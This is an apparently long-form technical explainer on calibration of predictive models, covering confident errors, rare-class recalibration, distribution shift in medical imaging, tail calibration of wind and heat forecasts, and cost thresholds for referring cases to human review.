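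Wide bins can completely hide overconfidence in a small group of predictions. Suppose 100 predictions include 9.9 fewer correct ones than their confidence implies, and they share a bin with 990 others that have a confidence of 0.96 and are right 97% of the time. The 990 include 9.9 more correct predictions than their confidence implies, so the bin's average confidence equals its accuracy.

Splitting the data into small groups reveals more detail but adds noise. With 20 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, even a perfectly calibrated model will show an average gap of about 0.07 between confidence and accuracy by chance. An analyst can test whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, but Lane points out that no real model is calibrated exactly, so every one fails such a test given enough data. The size of the gap and its consequences therefore matter more than whether the model passes.

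### The Calibrated Size Ratio

Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, proposed a measure that gives confident errors more weight. Their Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR) is

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}} \frac{1}{1-c_i},$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence in prediction $i$ and the sum runs over the wrong predictions only. A calibrated model makes one error per 1,000 predictions at a confidence of 0.999, so each error at that level counts as 1,000. An error at 0.6 counts as 2.5. For a calibrated model these counts add up to about $N$, which makes the ratio about 1. A higher ratio indicates overconfidence.

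In the example, the errors among the 9,900 calibrated predictions add up to 9,900. The ten confident errors add another 10,000, so the ratio is 19,900/10,000, or 1.99. A calibrated model would need about twice as many predictions to produce these errors. The ratio is almost the same, 1.97, in the version where the wide bin hid the problem.

A low ECE puts no limit on the CSR. Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove this by taking any set of $N$ predictions with at least one error, setting that error aside, and choosing confidences that perfectly calibrate every bin of the remaining predictions. They then give the error a confidence of $1-\delta$, which adds less than $1/N$ to ECE but at least $1/(N\delta)$ to the CSR. With 10,000 predictions and a $\delta$ of one in a billion, ECE stays below 0.0001 while the CSR is at least 100,000. Real models are unlikely to look like this, but the proof shows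 that no ECE threshold can rule out extreme overconfidence.

The CSR also varies by chance. For a calibrated model its standard deviation is approximately

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{1-c_i}},$$

with the sum over all predictions, right and wrong. If the 9,900 calibrated predictions in the example all have a confidence of 0.9, $\sigma$ is 0.043, and a ratio of 1.99 is far too high to be chance.

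### Results on 15 datasets

Martin-Maroto and colleagues tested the ratio on 15 public datasets, including data on incomes, credit-card defaults, breast tumours and small photographs. They used XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, and compared its raw scores with scores recalibrated on separate data.

| Scores | CSR more than 1 standard deviation above 1 | CSR more than 3 standard deviations above 1 |
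|---|---|---|
| Raw | 6 of 15 datasets | 2 of 15 |
| Isotonic regression | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Platt scaling | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

About 16% of calibrated models, or two or three out of 15, would exceed one standard deviation by chance, so the Platt result is not concerning. Isotonic regression did badly because it assigns a confidence of exactly 1 to its top step whenever every held-out case on that step was right. On the income data, it improved ECE from 0.030 to 0.012 and the Brier score from 0.107 to 0.092, but it raised the CSR from 0.95 to about 33,000.

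A wrong prediction with a confidence of exactly 1 would make this ratio infinite, so the researchers capped all confidence scores at 0.99999999. An error at the cap counts as 100 million predictions. The highest ratio in the study, 2.6 million for breast tumours after isotonic regression, comes from three errors in about 114 cases, all at the cap. With a cap of 0.999999, it would have been about 26,000. The size of the ratio is therefore arbitrary here, but it correctly shows that all three errors had a confidence of practically 100%.

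The CSR is still an average. If the other 9,900 predictions in the example had been underconfident, with half as many errors as their confidence implied, the ratio would have dropped from 1.99 to about 1.5. An analyst who wants to find confident errors should calculate the ratio separately for high scores and for important groups.

A low ratio on a small test set is weak evidence of safety, because errors at very high confidence are rare and may not have occurred yet. In one simulation by Martin-Maroto and colleagues, most scores were close to 1 and perfectly calibrated. With 100 predictions per test, the ratio averaged 0.48 instead of 1.

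### How much data high confidence needs

Suppose a model got all 40 held-out cases in its top group right. Isotonic regression would give the group a confidence of 1, but 40 cases can't support that. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

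For 40 cases the bound is 7.2%, so the data are compatible with a confidence of only 93%. Medical researchers use the same approximation, called the rule of three, for side effects that did not occur in a drug trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that they also apply it within subgroups such as age bands, and that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower.

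The table shows how many cases it takes to support a given confidence with 95% certainty.

| Confidence to support | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |

A model with a true error rate of 0.1% has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error. To pass this test reliably, a model needs an error rate well below 0.1%, even though the test is only meant to support 99.9% confidence.

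The cases must also be of the relevant kind. If 30 of 3,000 error-free cases involve a rare disease, the bound on the error rate for that disease is about 10%. The Würzburg study had 314 scans with a bleed, so even if the software had found every bleed, the study could have supported only about 99% confidence on such scans.

Errors in the labels also limit what a test can show. In Würzburg, the 12 bleeds found only on a second look amount to 0.4% of all scans. Labels with that many mistakes can't confirm an error rate of 0.1%, however many scans the hospital adds.

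Refuting high confidence takes far less data than confirming it. If a confidence of 0.999 is accurate, two or more errors in 100 cases should occur only about 0.5% of the time. Two errors are therefore good reason to distrust the score, whereas 100 cases without an error show only that the error rate is probably below 3%.

The simple bound assumes that the analyst fixed the number of cases in advance. If a team restarts the count after every error, it will eventually get 3,000 error-free cases in a row, even with a poor model. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a bound on the probability that the next input causes a kind of failure not seen before. This bound is designed to hold throughout the test with high probability, so the team can stop once it falls below an acceptable level. Like the rule of three, it covers only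 inputs drawn from the same source as the test cases.

### Rare classes and pooled recalibration

A rare disease usually has few cases in both the training data and the recalibration data. Suppose a network gives 1,000 held-out predictions a confidence of 0.90. It labels 950 of them with a common disease and gets 874 right (92%). It labels the other 50 with a rare disease and gets 26 right (52%). Since 900 of the 1,000 are right overall, recalibration that pools all the predictions leaves the score at 0.90 for both diseases.

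*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes this problem on versions of the CIFAR-100 image dataset with deliberately unequal class sizes. Miscalibration was much worse than on balanced data because common classes dominated the confidence levels where most predictions fell. Most recalibration methods also got sharply worse as class sizes became more unequal.

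Models can be overconfident or underconfident on rare classes. In *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (2025), models became more overconfident when the researchers pooled the rarer species. By contrast, *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that in tests on artificially unequal image classes, the common classes remained overconfident after pooled calibration while the rare ones were underconfident. So a hospital can't correct its scores for rare diseases simply by lowering them all.

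The bird study also found, unexpectedly, that calibration measured separately for each species looked better for rarer species. One possible reason is that a rare bird is absent from almost every recording, so a constant probability of 0.001 could be well calibrated and still useless, like Model B's constant score. The study leaves open how far calibration metrics can be trusted for rare classes.

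### Recalibrating each class separately

The obvious remedy is to correct the scores for each class separately. In the example, this would change the score to 0.92 for the common disease and 0.52 for the rare one. With only 50 cases, the figure for the rare disease has a standard error of 0.07, so the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.66. Any value in that range is still a better guide than 0.90, but narrowing it to within 0.03 either way would take over 1,000 predictions of the rare disease.

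Correcting a rare class separately can also make its scores less accurate. If the true value for the rare disease were 0.88, the pooled score would be off by only 0.02, while an estimate from 50 cases would typically be off by more. One compromise, suggested in the bird study, is to fit a single correction for all the rare species together. This gives the correction more data but assumes that the model misjudges rare species in similar ways.

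*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* uses a model's confidence to estimate how well the model performs on new, unlabelled data. When the new images came only from the two rarest classes, estimates based on pooled calibration were off by an average of 27.0 points. Calibrating each class separately reduced the average error to 21.7 points, which is still far too large for someone deciding whether to keep using the model.

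*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) tries to predict the correction for a class with no calibration data, using the class's weights in the network's last layer. The researchers tested it on ImageNet classes whose calibration data they had deleted, but the network had learned these classes from plenty of training images. In models trained on data with truly rare classes, including a large collection of plant photographs, the weights for rare classes differed more from the average than those for common classes. The tests' favorable conditions may therefore not hold for rare classes, which need the method most.

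If there is too little data to correct the model's errors on a class, the system can treat that class more cautiously. In *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026), a model outputs a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single one. The method finds diagnoses that these sets leave out too often and includes them more readily. It does the same for every diagnosis with too few validation cases to show that the model handles it well. This probably makes the sets larger, which means more work for whoever has to choose between the diagnoses.

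### When the frequency of a disease changes

A score can also become wrong because a disease is more or less common than in the training data. If scans with and without a bleed each look the same as before, the correction follows from Bayes' theorem:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

Here $p$ is the original probability of a bleed, $p'$ is the corrected one, and $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the old and new shares of scans with a bleed.

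Suppose a network is perfectly calibrated on data where 35% of scans show a bleed, as in the training data for the Würzburg software. At a hospital where only 10% of scans do, a bleed that the network reports with 80% confidence really has a probability of 45%. The network is also underconfident about clear scans, since a "no bleed" result reported at 80% should be 95%. The overall ECE could still be small if the two errors fell in the same bins and offset each other, even though a reader would be misled about nearly every alarm.

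This correction needs only the new frequency of the disease, which a hospital can often estimate from past reports. But the correction fails if the scans themselves have changed, for instance because the hospital sees milder bleeds or uses a different scanner.

### Unfamiliar inputs

If someone mistakenly gives a head-scan network a picture of a knee, softmax still divides all the probability among "no bleed", "bleed" and "unreadable", and the confidence may be high.

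Part of the reason is the design of the networks. Many use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Once an input is far from the training data, moving it further in the same direction changes such a network's raw scores along straight lines. This usually widens the gap between the two highest scores, and as the gap grows, the confidence approaches 1. According to work cited by Lane, this is a core reason for overconfidence far from the training data.

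Less obvious changes are more common. Another hospital may use a different scanner, stain its tissue samples differently or treat older patients. Researchers call such changes distribution shift. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) reported what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of how reliable uncertainty estimates remain under shift.

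Many later studies created shifts artificially, for example by blurring images or adding noise. Methods that do well on these shifts may still do poorly on real ones. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that AugMix, a training method that makes heavy use of altered images, did well on artificial corruptions but poorly on real shifts.

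### Tests on medical images from other sources

Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026), in *MVC-Bench*, tested models that link images to text on retinal photographs, tissue samples and chest X-rays. They adapted each model to one collection and then tried it on others. Without any added calibration method, ECE was worse on the new collections in all 12 combinations of model and image type. On average it rose from 0.067 to 0.195. These are some of the results:

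| Model and images | Accuracy, same source | Accuracy, new source | ECE, same source | ECE, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, retina | 69.2% | 32.9% | 0.044 | 0.337 |
| QuiltNet, tissue | 86.7% | 46.5% | 0.062 | 0.282 |
| BioMedCLIP, X-ray | 73.6% | 74.6% | 0.078 | 0.090 |
| MedCLIP, X-ray | 65.8% | 79.2% | 0.240 | 0.290 |

The first two models made far more errors on the new images, and their confidence did not fall enough to match. MedCLIP became more accurate on the new X-rays, but its calibration got worse, so a hospital can't assume that a model's confidence scores are still reliable just because its accuracy hasn't dropped.

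Testing calibration methods on the original images is also a poor way to choose one for use on new images. Sharifdeen and colleagues ranked seven methods by ECE on the original images and again on the new ones, and compared the rankings in 30 tests. The average correlation was −0.06, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation, and none of the 30 correlations was significantly positive. Because each test compared only seven methods, only a very strong correlation would have been significant, but the average doesn't suggest even a moderate one.

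The team's method had the lowest ECE in 10 of the 12 combinations on the original images, but in only 4 on the new ones. With one retinal model, it reached an ECE of 0.024 on the original images and 0.237 on the new ones. The same model without the method had an ECE of 0.154 on the new images.

### What helps under distribution shift

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) looked for calibration methods that work on real dataset shifts. They trained 420 models for eight tasks, four of them medical: judging breast density on mammograms, finding disease on chest X-rays, grading eye disease and detecting cancer in tissue samples.

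The team got the best results by fine-tuning foundation models, which are large networks already trained on huge image collections, and combining them in ensembles of three. Fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, whichever recalibration method the team used. Ensembles were better calibrated than their members. Recalibrating each member before averaging worked best, although recalibrating the finished ensemble often gave better results on familiar data.

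For a single model, the most effective step was adding pictures of textures, unrelated to the task, to the images used for recalibration. About one texture for every ten ordinary images was enough. With these pictures, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a more complicated method designed for shifts. In ensembles, however, adding textures often made calibration worse.

Temperature scaling adjusts only a single number, so it can't learn to recognize unfamiliar images, and the textures presumably lower confidence on every image. Suppose a model always has a confidence of 0.95 and is right 95% of the time at its original hospital but 85% at another. Lowering its confidence to 0.90 reduces the gap between confidence and accuracy at the other hospital from 0.10 to 0.05, but creates a gap of 0.05 at the original one. Roschewitz and colleagues found this kind of trade-off on several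 datasets. Whether the trade-off is worth accepting depends on how likely a shift is and how much harm overconfidence would do.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector avoids this trade-off in principle, because it lowers confidence or triggers human review only when an input looks unusual. One common kind measures how far an image is from the nearest training images in the network's internal representation. Another uses the overall size of the network's raw scores, which softmax discards.

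The evidence for both is mixed. Roschewitz and colleagues tested a method that adjusts the temperature for each case according to its distance from nearby training images. It improved calibration considerably on mammograms, had little effect on chest X-rays, and made calibration worse for some methods on tissue samples. An older paper, *Trust Issues* (2020), concluded that uncertainty estimates do not reliably detect unfamiliar cases in tables of patient records.

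False alarms are a problem even for a good detector. Suppose 1% of 10,000 scans are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the ordinary scans. It will flag 95 unfamiliar scans and 495 ordinary ones, so only 16% of its alarms will be genuine, and radiologists may well start ignoring them.

Some shifts also can't be detected from a single case. If bleeds become rarer at a hospital, each scan looks as familiar as before, but the model's probabilities are wrong. A rare disease that closely resembles a common one may not look unusual either.

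### Monitoring calibration locally

A hospital can find such problems by comparing the model's confidence scores with outcomes for its own patients. It needs separate figures for high-confidence predictions, for each important diagnosis and for each scanner. When a diagnosis is too rare for a useful expected calibration error (ECE), staff can compare the number of errors with the number the scores imply.

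Suppose a model labels ten scans a month with a rare diagnosis, always at a confidence of 0.99. If it were calibrated, it would average 0.2 errors over two months, and the chance of it making two or more would be about 1.7%. If staff find two errors, that is enough to justify having a person check every such scan until the cause is clear, though twenty scans are far too few to estimate a new score.

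Checking calibration in many groups will produce some false alarms. A hospital that tests 20 diagnoses every month at the usual 5% significance level can expect about 12 false alarms a year, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. It can reduce that number by setting a stricter level or waiting for a second month of data before changing anything, but then it will take longer to notice a real problem.

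Monitoring also depends on finding out whether confident predictions were right. If a hospital sends only low-confidence scans to a radiologist, it may never learn about errors the model made with 0.999 confidence, so it also has to check some of the high-confidence scans.

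## Extreme values in regression

A regression model makes a confident error when the true value falls far outside the range it predicted. Such errors can be much more common than the model implies, even if its intervals have the right coverage.

Suppose a model forecasts a river's height every day and uses a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cm for its errors. The errors actually follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation. This distribution has a taller peak and heavier tails, so most errors are smaller than the model implies and a few are far larger. The model's 95% interval extends 19.6 cm either side of the forecast and contains the true height 95.7% of the time, so someone who checked only coverage would think the model slightly too cautious.

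| Size of error | Share the model predicts | Actual share | Actual / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 20 cm | 4.55% | 4.05% | 0.9 |
| Over 30 cm | 0.27% | 1.38% | 5 |
| Over 40 cm | 0.0063% | 0.62% | 97 |
| Over 50 cm | 0.000057% | 0.32% | 5,650 |

An error of more than 40 cm occurs about once in 162 days, but would occur about once in 43 years if the model were right.

Other standard checks don't help much here. In a histogram of probability integral transforms with ten bars, the two outermost bars would each hold 5.7% of the outcomes instead of 10%. That usually means the predicted distributions are too wide, but narrowing them would make the model underestimate the chance of errors over 40 cm even more. A 95% conformal interval would guarantee that only about 5% of outcomes fall outside it, but it wouldn't limit how far outside they fall. The simplest check is to count the large errors.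 Three years of forecasts would contain about seven errors over 40 cm, while the model predicts 0.07.

### How often extremes occur, and how large they are

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of check into a definition. A forecast is tail calibrated if extremes occur as often as it implies and, when they occur, are as large as it implies.

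The occurrence condition uses a high threshold $t$, such as a wind speed of 12.5 metres per second. If $Y$ is the outcome and $F(t)$ is the forecast probability that it will be at most $t$, then

$$\frac{P(Y > t)}{E[1 - F(t)]} = 1.$$

For example, if the forecasts for 10,000 days give an average probability of 1% to winds above 12.5 m/s, about 100 days should have such winds. If 150 days do, the occurrence ratio is 1.5.

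The severity condition applies only to the days above the threshold. Suppose a forecast gives a 2% chance of more than 12.5 m/s and a 0.5% chance of more than 15 m/s. It therefore implies that a wind above 12.5 has a 25% chance of also being above 15. If the wind turns out to be exactly 15 m/s, it gets a severity value of 0.75, because the forecast put 75% of its probability above the threshold on weaker winds. In general the value is

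$$F_t(Y) = \frac{F(Y) - F(t)}{1 - F(t)}.$$

Over all days above the threshold, these values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near 1 mean that the extremes are larger than forecast.

A forecast can pass the severity check and still be badly wrong about how often extremes occur. Suppose the true chance of wind above 12.5 m/s is 10% and the true chance of wind above 15 m/s is 2.5%, but a forecast gives 1% and 0.25%. The forecast correctly implies that a quarter of winds above 12.5 m/s are also above 15 m/s, but winds above 12.5 m/s occur ten times as often as it predicts.

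The occurrence ratio can also look perfect when the sizes are wrong, as Allen and colleagues show with a "misinformed forecaster". In a simplified version, daily rainfall follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 mm on half of all days and 10 mm on the other half. The forecaster doesn't know which distribution applies each day and picks one at random. The average chance of more than 20 mm is 6.8% both in the forecasts and in reality, so the occurrence ratio is 1. But nearly all days above 20 mm come from the 10 mm distribution, and the forecaster chose the 2 mm distribution for half of them. For that half, the forecast implies that rain above 20 mm will exceed the threshold by an average of 2 mm, but the real excess averages 10 mm. As a result, about 37% of all the severity values fall in the top tenth of the range.

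An occurrence ratio that approaches 1 as the threshold rises is sufficient only if the model issues the same distribution every time. In that case, the frequencies at all high thresholds also determine how large the extremes are. The river model uses the same error distribution every day, so the last column of the table is enough to show that its tail is wrong.

Allen and colleagues define tail calibration in the limit, as the threshold approaches the largest possible outcome. Analysts have to check it at lower thresholds, where they still have data.

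### Why a good average score doesn't protect the tail

Forecasters usually train and compare models with a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecast is the true distribution. Log loss and the Brier score are both proper. For predicted numbers, a common choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\bigr)^2\, dz,$$

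where $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome $y$ is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is the Brier score for the question "will the outcome be at most $z$?", added up over every possible $z$.

However, no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution from a forecast with the wrong tail behaviour, a result Allen and colleagues take from a 2019 paper by Brehmer and Strokorb. Many proper scoring rules give the true distribution a strictly better expected score than any other forecast, but the difference can be arbitrarily small even when the forecast's tail behaviour is wrong.

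Suppose the river model's errors follow the normal distribution on 99.9% of days and the Student t distribution on the other 0.1%, without any sign of which days are which. The model uses the normal distribution every day. If $G$ is the true distribution, the model's expected CRPS exceeds the best possible one by

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(F(z) - G(z)\bigr)^2\, dz.$$

Here $F - G$ is a thousandth of what it would be if the Student t applied every day, so the excess is a millionth as large. No realistic test would detect it. Yet errors beyond six standard deviations occur about once in 500,000 forecasts, whereas the model implies once in 500 million. Making the Student t days rarer shrinks the excess towards zero, but the model still understates the probability of sufficiently extreme errors by an arbitrarily large factor.

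Neither combining several scoring rules nor giving extra weight to large outcomes solves the problem. But the result is about the far tail. At a threshold that outcomes often exceed, a poor forecast can still show up in its score, and with enough data the Student t would get a better CRPS in the original river example.

Minimizing a proper score can also produce a model that is calibrated neither overall nor in the tail. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, simulated 100,000 outcomes and two imperfect forecasts of them. The first forecast was calibrated overall but not for the largest 5% of outcomes. The second was correct for the large outcomes but too spread out on the low side. The mixture with the lowest log loss was 72% the first forecast and 28% the second. Its loss was 1.52, compared with 1.53 and 1.58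 for the two forecasts alone, but it lacked the first forecast's overall calibration and the second's tail calibration.

### Wind speeds at 124 UK stations

Wessel and colleagues then tested real three-day-ahead forecasts of wind speed at 124 UK weather stations. They trained models on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested them on the following 15 months. The models turned the UK Met Office's ensemble forecast, a set of simulations with slightly different starting conditions, into a probability distribution for each station. The study counted any wind above 12.5 m/s as extreme, a speed that about 2.5% of the training observations exceeded.

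The study compared three types of model, all trained to minimize the CRPS. The simplest used linear formulas to predict the centre and spread of a normal distribution cut off at zero. The second replaced the formulas with a neural network. The third was a generative network that produced 250 possible wind speeds for each forecast, without assuming a shape for the distribution.

The simplest model was well calibrated overall, but its tail was too light, meaning that strong winds were stronger than it implied. More flexible models did not reliably fix this. The team trained the neural network 100 times, changing only the random elements of training, such as the starting weights. All 100 networks had similar CRPS values and good overall calibration, but above 12.5 m/s some were reasonably well calibrated and others were severely miscalibrated. The 100 generative networks also varied widely,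 and all were miscalibrated in the tail. If a weather service trained one network and checked only its average performance, the quality of its storm forecasts would depend on chance.

As a remedy, Wessel and colleagues added a penalty for tail miscalibration to the CRPS during training. They sorted the severity values $z_{(1)} \le \dots \le z_{(m)}$ of the $m$ extreme outcomes, multiplied them by the occurrence ratio $O_t$, and measured the average distance from evenly spaced values:

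$$\text{tail miscalibration} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\,O_t\, z_{(i)} - \frac{i}{m}\right|.$$

They also tried a gentler approach, which counts the part of the CRPS above 12.5 m/s more heavily. The table shows how each approach changed calibration on the test data, with each addition given a weight of 5. For the two kinds of network, it compares averages over 100 training runs.

| Model | Addition to the CRPS | Tail calibration | Overall calibration |
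|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formulas | Tail penalty | 65% better | 187% worse |
| Linear formulas | Extra weight on strong winds | 45% better | 14% worse |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | 2% better | 16% worse |
| Neural network | Extra weight on strong winds | 49% better | 10% better |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | 57% better | 42% worse |
| Generative network | Extra weight on strong winds | 49% better | 1% better |

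The trade-off in the first row is better than it looks, because the two percentages have very different starting points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tail miscalibration fell from 0.200 to 0.070 while overall miscalibration rose from 0.010 to 0.029. Tail miscalibration would improve by 65% and overall miscalibration would worsen by about 190%, but the improvement would be 0.130 and the deterioration only 0.019. Wessel and colleagues report the same pattern. The linear model was well calibrated overall to begin with, so the 65% improvement was a larger absolute change than the 187% deterioration.

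Even the absolute sizes don't show whether the trade-off is worthwhile, because overall calibration concerns every forecast and tail calibration only a few. A port that stops its cranes in strong winds might accept worse overall calibration for better calibration in the tail, but a wind farm that plans its daily output might not. The penalty also worsened the linear model's CRPS by 4.8%, whereas the extra weight on strong winds worsened it by only 0.1%.

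The penalty improved the neural network by 2% on average, and it also made the 100 networks much more alike in the tail. It helped those with the worst tails the most and slightly harmed some that were already good. For a weather service that trains only one network, a smaller chance of a very bad tail may matter more than the average improvement.

A wind of 12.5 m/s (45 km/h) is a strong breeze, not a destructive storm. The researchers wanted to study higher thresholds but had too little data. The test period allowed at most about 56,000 forecasts, of which perhaps 1,400 would have been for winds above the threshold, and many of those would have come from the same storms. The results may therefore not carry over to the winds that do most damage.

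### The trap of judging only the extremes

Judging forecasts of extremes only by their errors on days when an extreme occurred rewards forecasters who exaggerate. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

Suppose a town's afternoon temperature in July follows a normal distribution with a mean of 30 °C and a standard deviation of 3 °C, and the record is 36 °C. Anna forecasts 30 °C every day, the best she can do without further information. Ben always forecasts 37.1 °C. Measured by root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error), they compare as follows:

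| | Anna (30 °C) | Ben (37.1 °C) |
|---|---|---|
| Error on days above 36 °C | 7.2 °C | 1.0 °C |
| Error on all days | 3.0 °C | 7.7 °C |

Ben looks far better on the record-breaking days, although he predicts a new record every day and is wrong 97.7% of the time. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang et al., 2026) explains that the forecast that minimizes squared error on the selected days is $E[Y \mid Y > t]$, the average outcome given that an extreme occurs. This forecast doesn't depend on how likely the extreme was, so false alarms carry no penalty.

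Anna's forecasts also look worse when we select more extreme days. On days above 36, 37 and 38 °C, her forecasts are too low by an average of 7.1, 8.0 and 8.9 °C respectively. She has the long-run average exactly right, but someone who saw only these figures might conclude that she can't imagine temperatures beyond the record.

To avoid the trap, an analyst can fix the threshold in advance and score every day, whether or not an extreme occurs. One way is to calculate the CRPS only over values above the threshold:

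$$\int_{t}^{\infty} \bigl(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\bigr)^2\, dz.$$

If the temperature stays below $t$, any probability the forecast gave to values above $t$ adds to the score. The severity check, by contrast, uses only days above the threshold, so it can't detect false alarms. When Wessel and colleagues penalized poor severity values without the occurrence ratio, the severity values became more even but every other measure got much worse.

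### AI weather models and broken records

The same problem is central to a dispute over whether AI weather models can predict weather more extreme than anything in their training data. These models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving physical equations, and they often beat physics-based models on average.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It counts a record whenever the temperature or wind speed in a land grid cell went beyond that cell's 1979–2017 extreme for the calendar month. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave can set records in many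 neighbouring cells.

On these records, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records, and the amount by which they underestimated them grew almost linearly with the margin over the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have trouble extrapolating, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the old record.

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) object to the study on the grounds that Anna's errors also rise in nearly a straight line, without any such cap. Training with squared error pushes an AI model towards the average of all plausible outcomes, which is rarely extreme. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, which can be as extreme as what actually occurs.

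The forecaster's dilemma doesn't explain all of the evidence from Zhang and colleagues, who knew about it and ran checks that don't depend on selecting cases by whether a record was observed. In one, they used only cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record, and HRES did better, though on a much smaller set of events. HRES also did better when they counted false alarms alongside missed records.

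Biegert and colleagues, including Zhang, later compared HRES with three AI models on records in 2022, scoring the same forecasts with several measures. HRES tended to win on measures that counted only observed records, and the AI models generally won on measures that scored every case. Most of the AI models' errors in the tail were missed records, while most of HRES's were false alarms. One of the measures that favoured the AI models is itself biased, because it penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss when the errors are the same size on either side of the threshold.

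The differences came mainly from calibration rather than discrimination, which suggests that recalibration could fix much of the AI models' underestimation. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) recalibrated forecasts for 2020 in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* and found that GraphCast then beat HRES on monthly records for every type of weather and lead time tested. They fitted the correction to the same data used for the comparison, so the result shows how much information the forecasts contained, not how well a forecaster would have done at the time. By a similar measure, HRES was still best at short lead times in the 2022 comparison.

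Newer AI models produce an ensemble of possible outcomes, so their tail calibration can be tested directly. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them against the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on heat records over land in 2022. The occurrence ratios are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last column covers lead times from 12 hours to five days.

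| Ensemble | Occurrence ratio for records | Records hotter than every ensemble member |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | about 0.97 | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| Physics-based | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, statistically corrected | 0.72 | 9–16% |

Records occurred 48% more often than the physics-based ensemble forecast. The usual statistical correction overshot, and records then occurred 28% less often than the corrected ensemble forecast. The last column doesn't show this overprediction because it includes only days when a record was broken, and a forecast that predicts too many records looks good on those days. The AI ensembles also passed the severity check.

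The AI ensembles' lead over the physics-based one depended partly on the reference dataset. The comparison used the European Centre's analysis of each day's weather, which contained 795,818 heat records. ERA5, another widely used reconstruction, had 622,799, and only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI ensembles did not consistently beat the physics-based one when judged against ERA5. They did beat it when judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but even then about half of the station records were hotter than any member of the AI ensembles predicted.

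One year of heat records is also weak evidence about other extremes. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on records in 2022 and found an advantage over the physics-based ensemble for heat and cold at almost every lead time. For wind, the advantage shrank for more extreme records and longer lead times. Some of the AI ensembles scored better in the tail but still gave records too much or too little probability overall, which matters to anyone who issues a warning when the forecast probability passes a fixed level.

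## Choosing which cases a person reviews

Most hospitals and banks can't have someone check every prediction, so they need a rule for choosing which ones to review. The usual rule is selective prediction, which accepts the model's prediction when its confidence is above some threshold and refers the other cases to a person. The best threshold depends on how serious errors are and how much effort reviews take, so a round number such as 0.9 may not be the best choice.

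### The cost threshold

Suppose a wrong decision costs 100, a review costs 5, and the reviewer is wrong 2% of the time. If the model's confidence $c$ is accurate, letting it decide costs $100(1-c)$ on average. Review costs 5 for the reviewer's time plus $0.02 \times 100 = 2$ for her own errors, or 7 in total. Review is therefore cheaper when the confidence is below 0.93. With an error cost $E$, a review cost $r$ and a reviewer error rate $h$, the rule is to refer a case if

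$$(1-c)E > r + hE, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad c < 1 - \frac{r}{E} - h.$$

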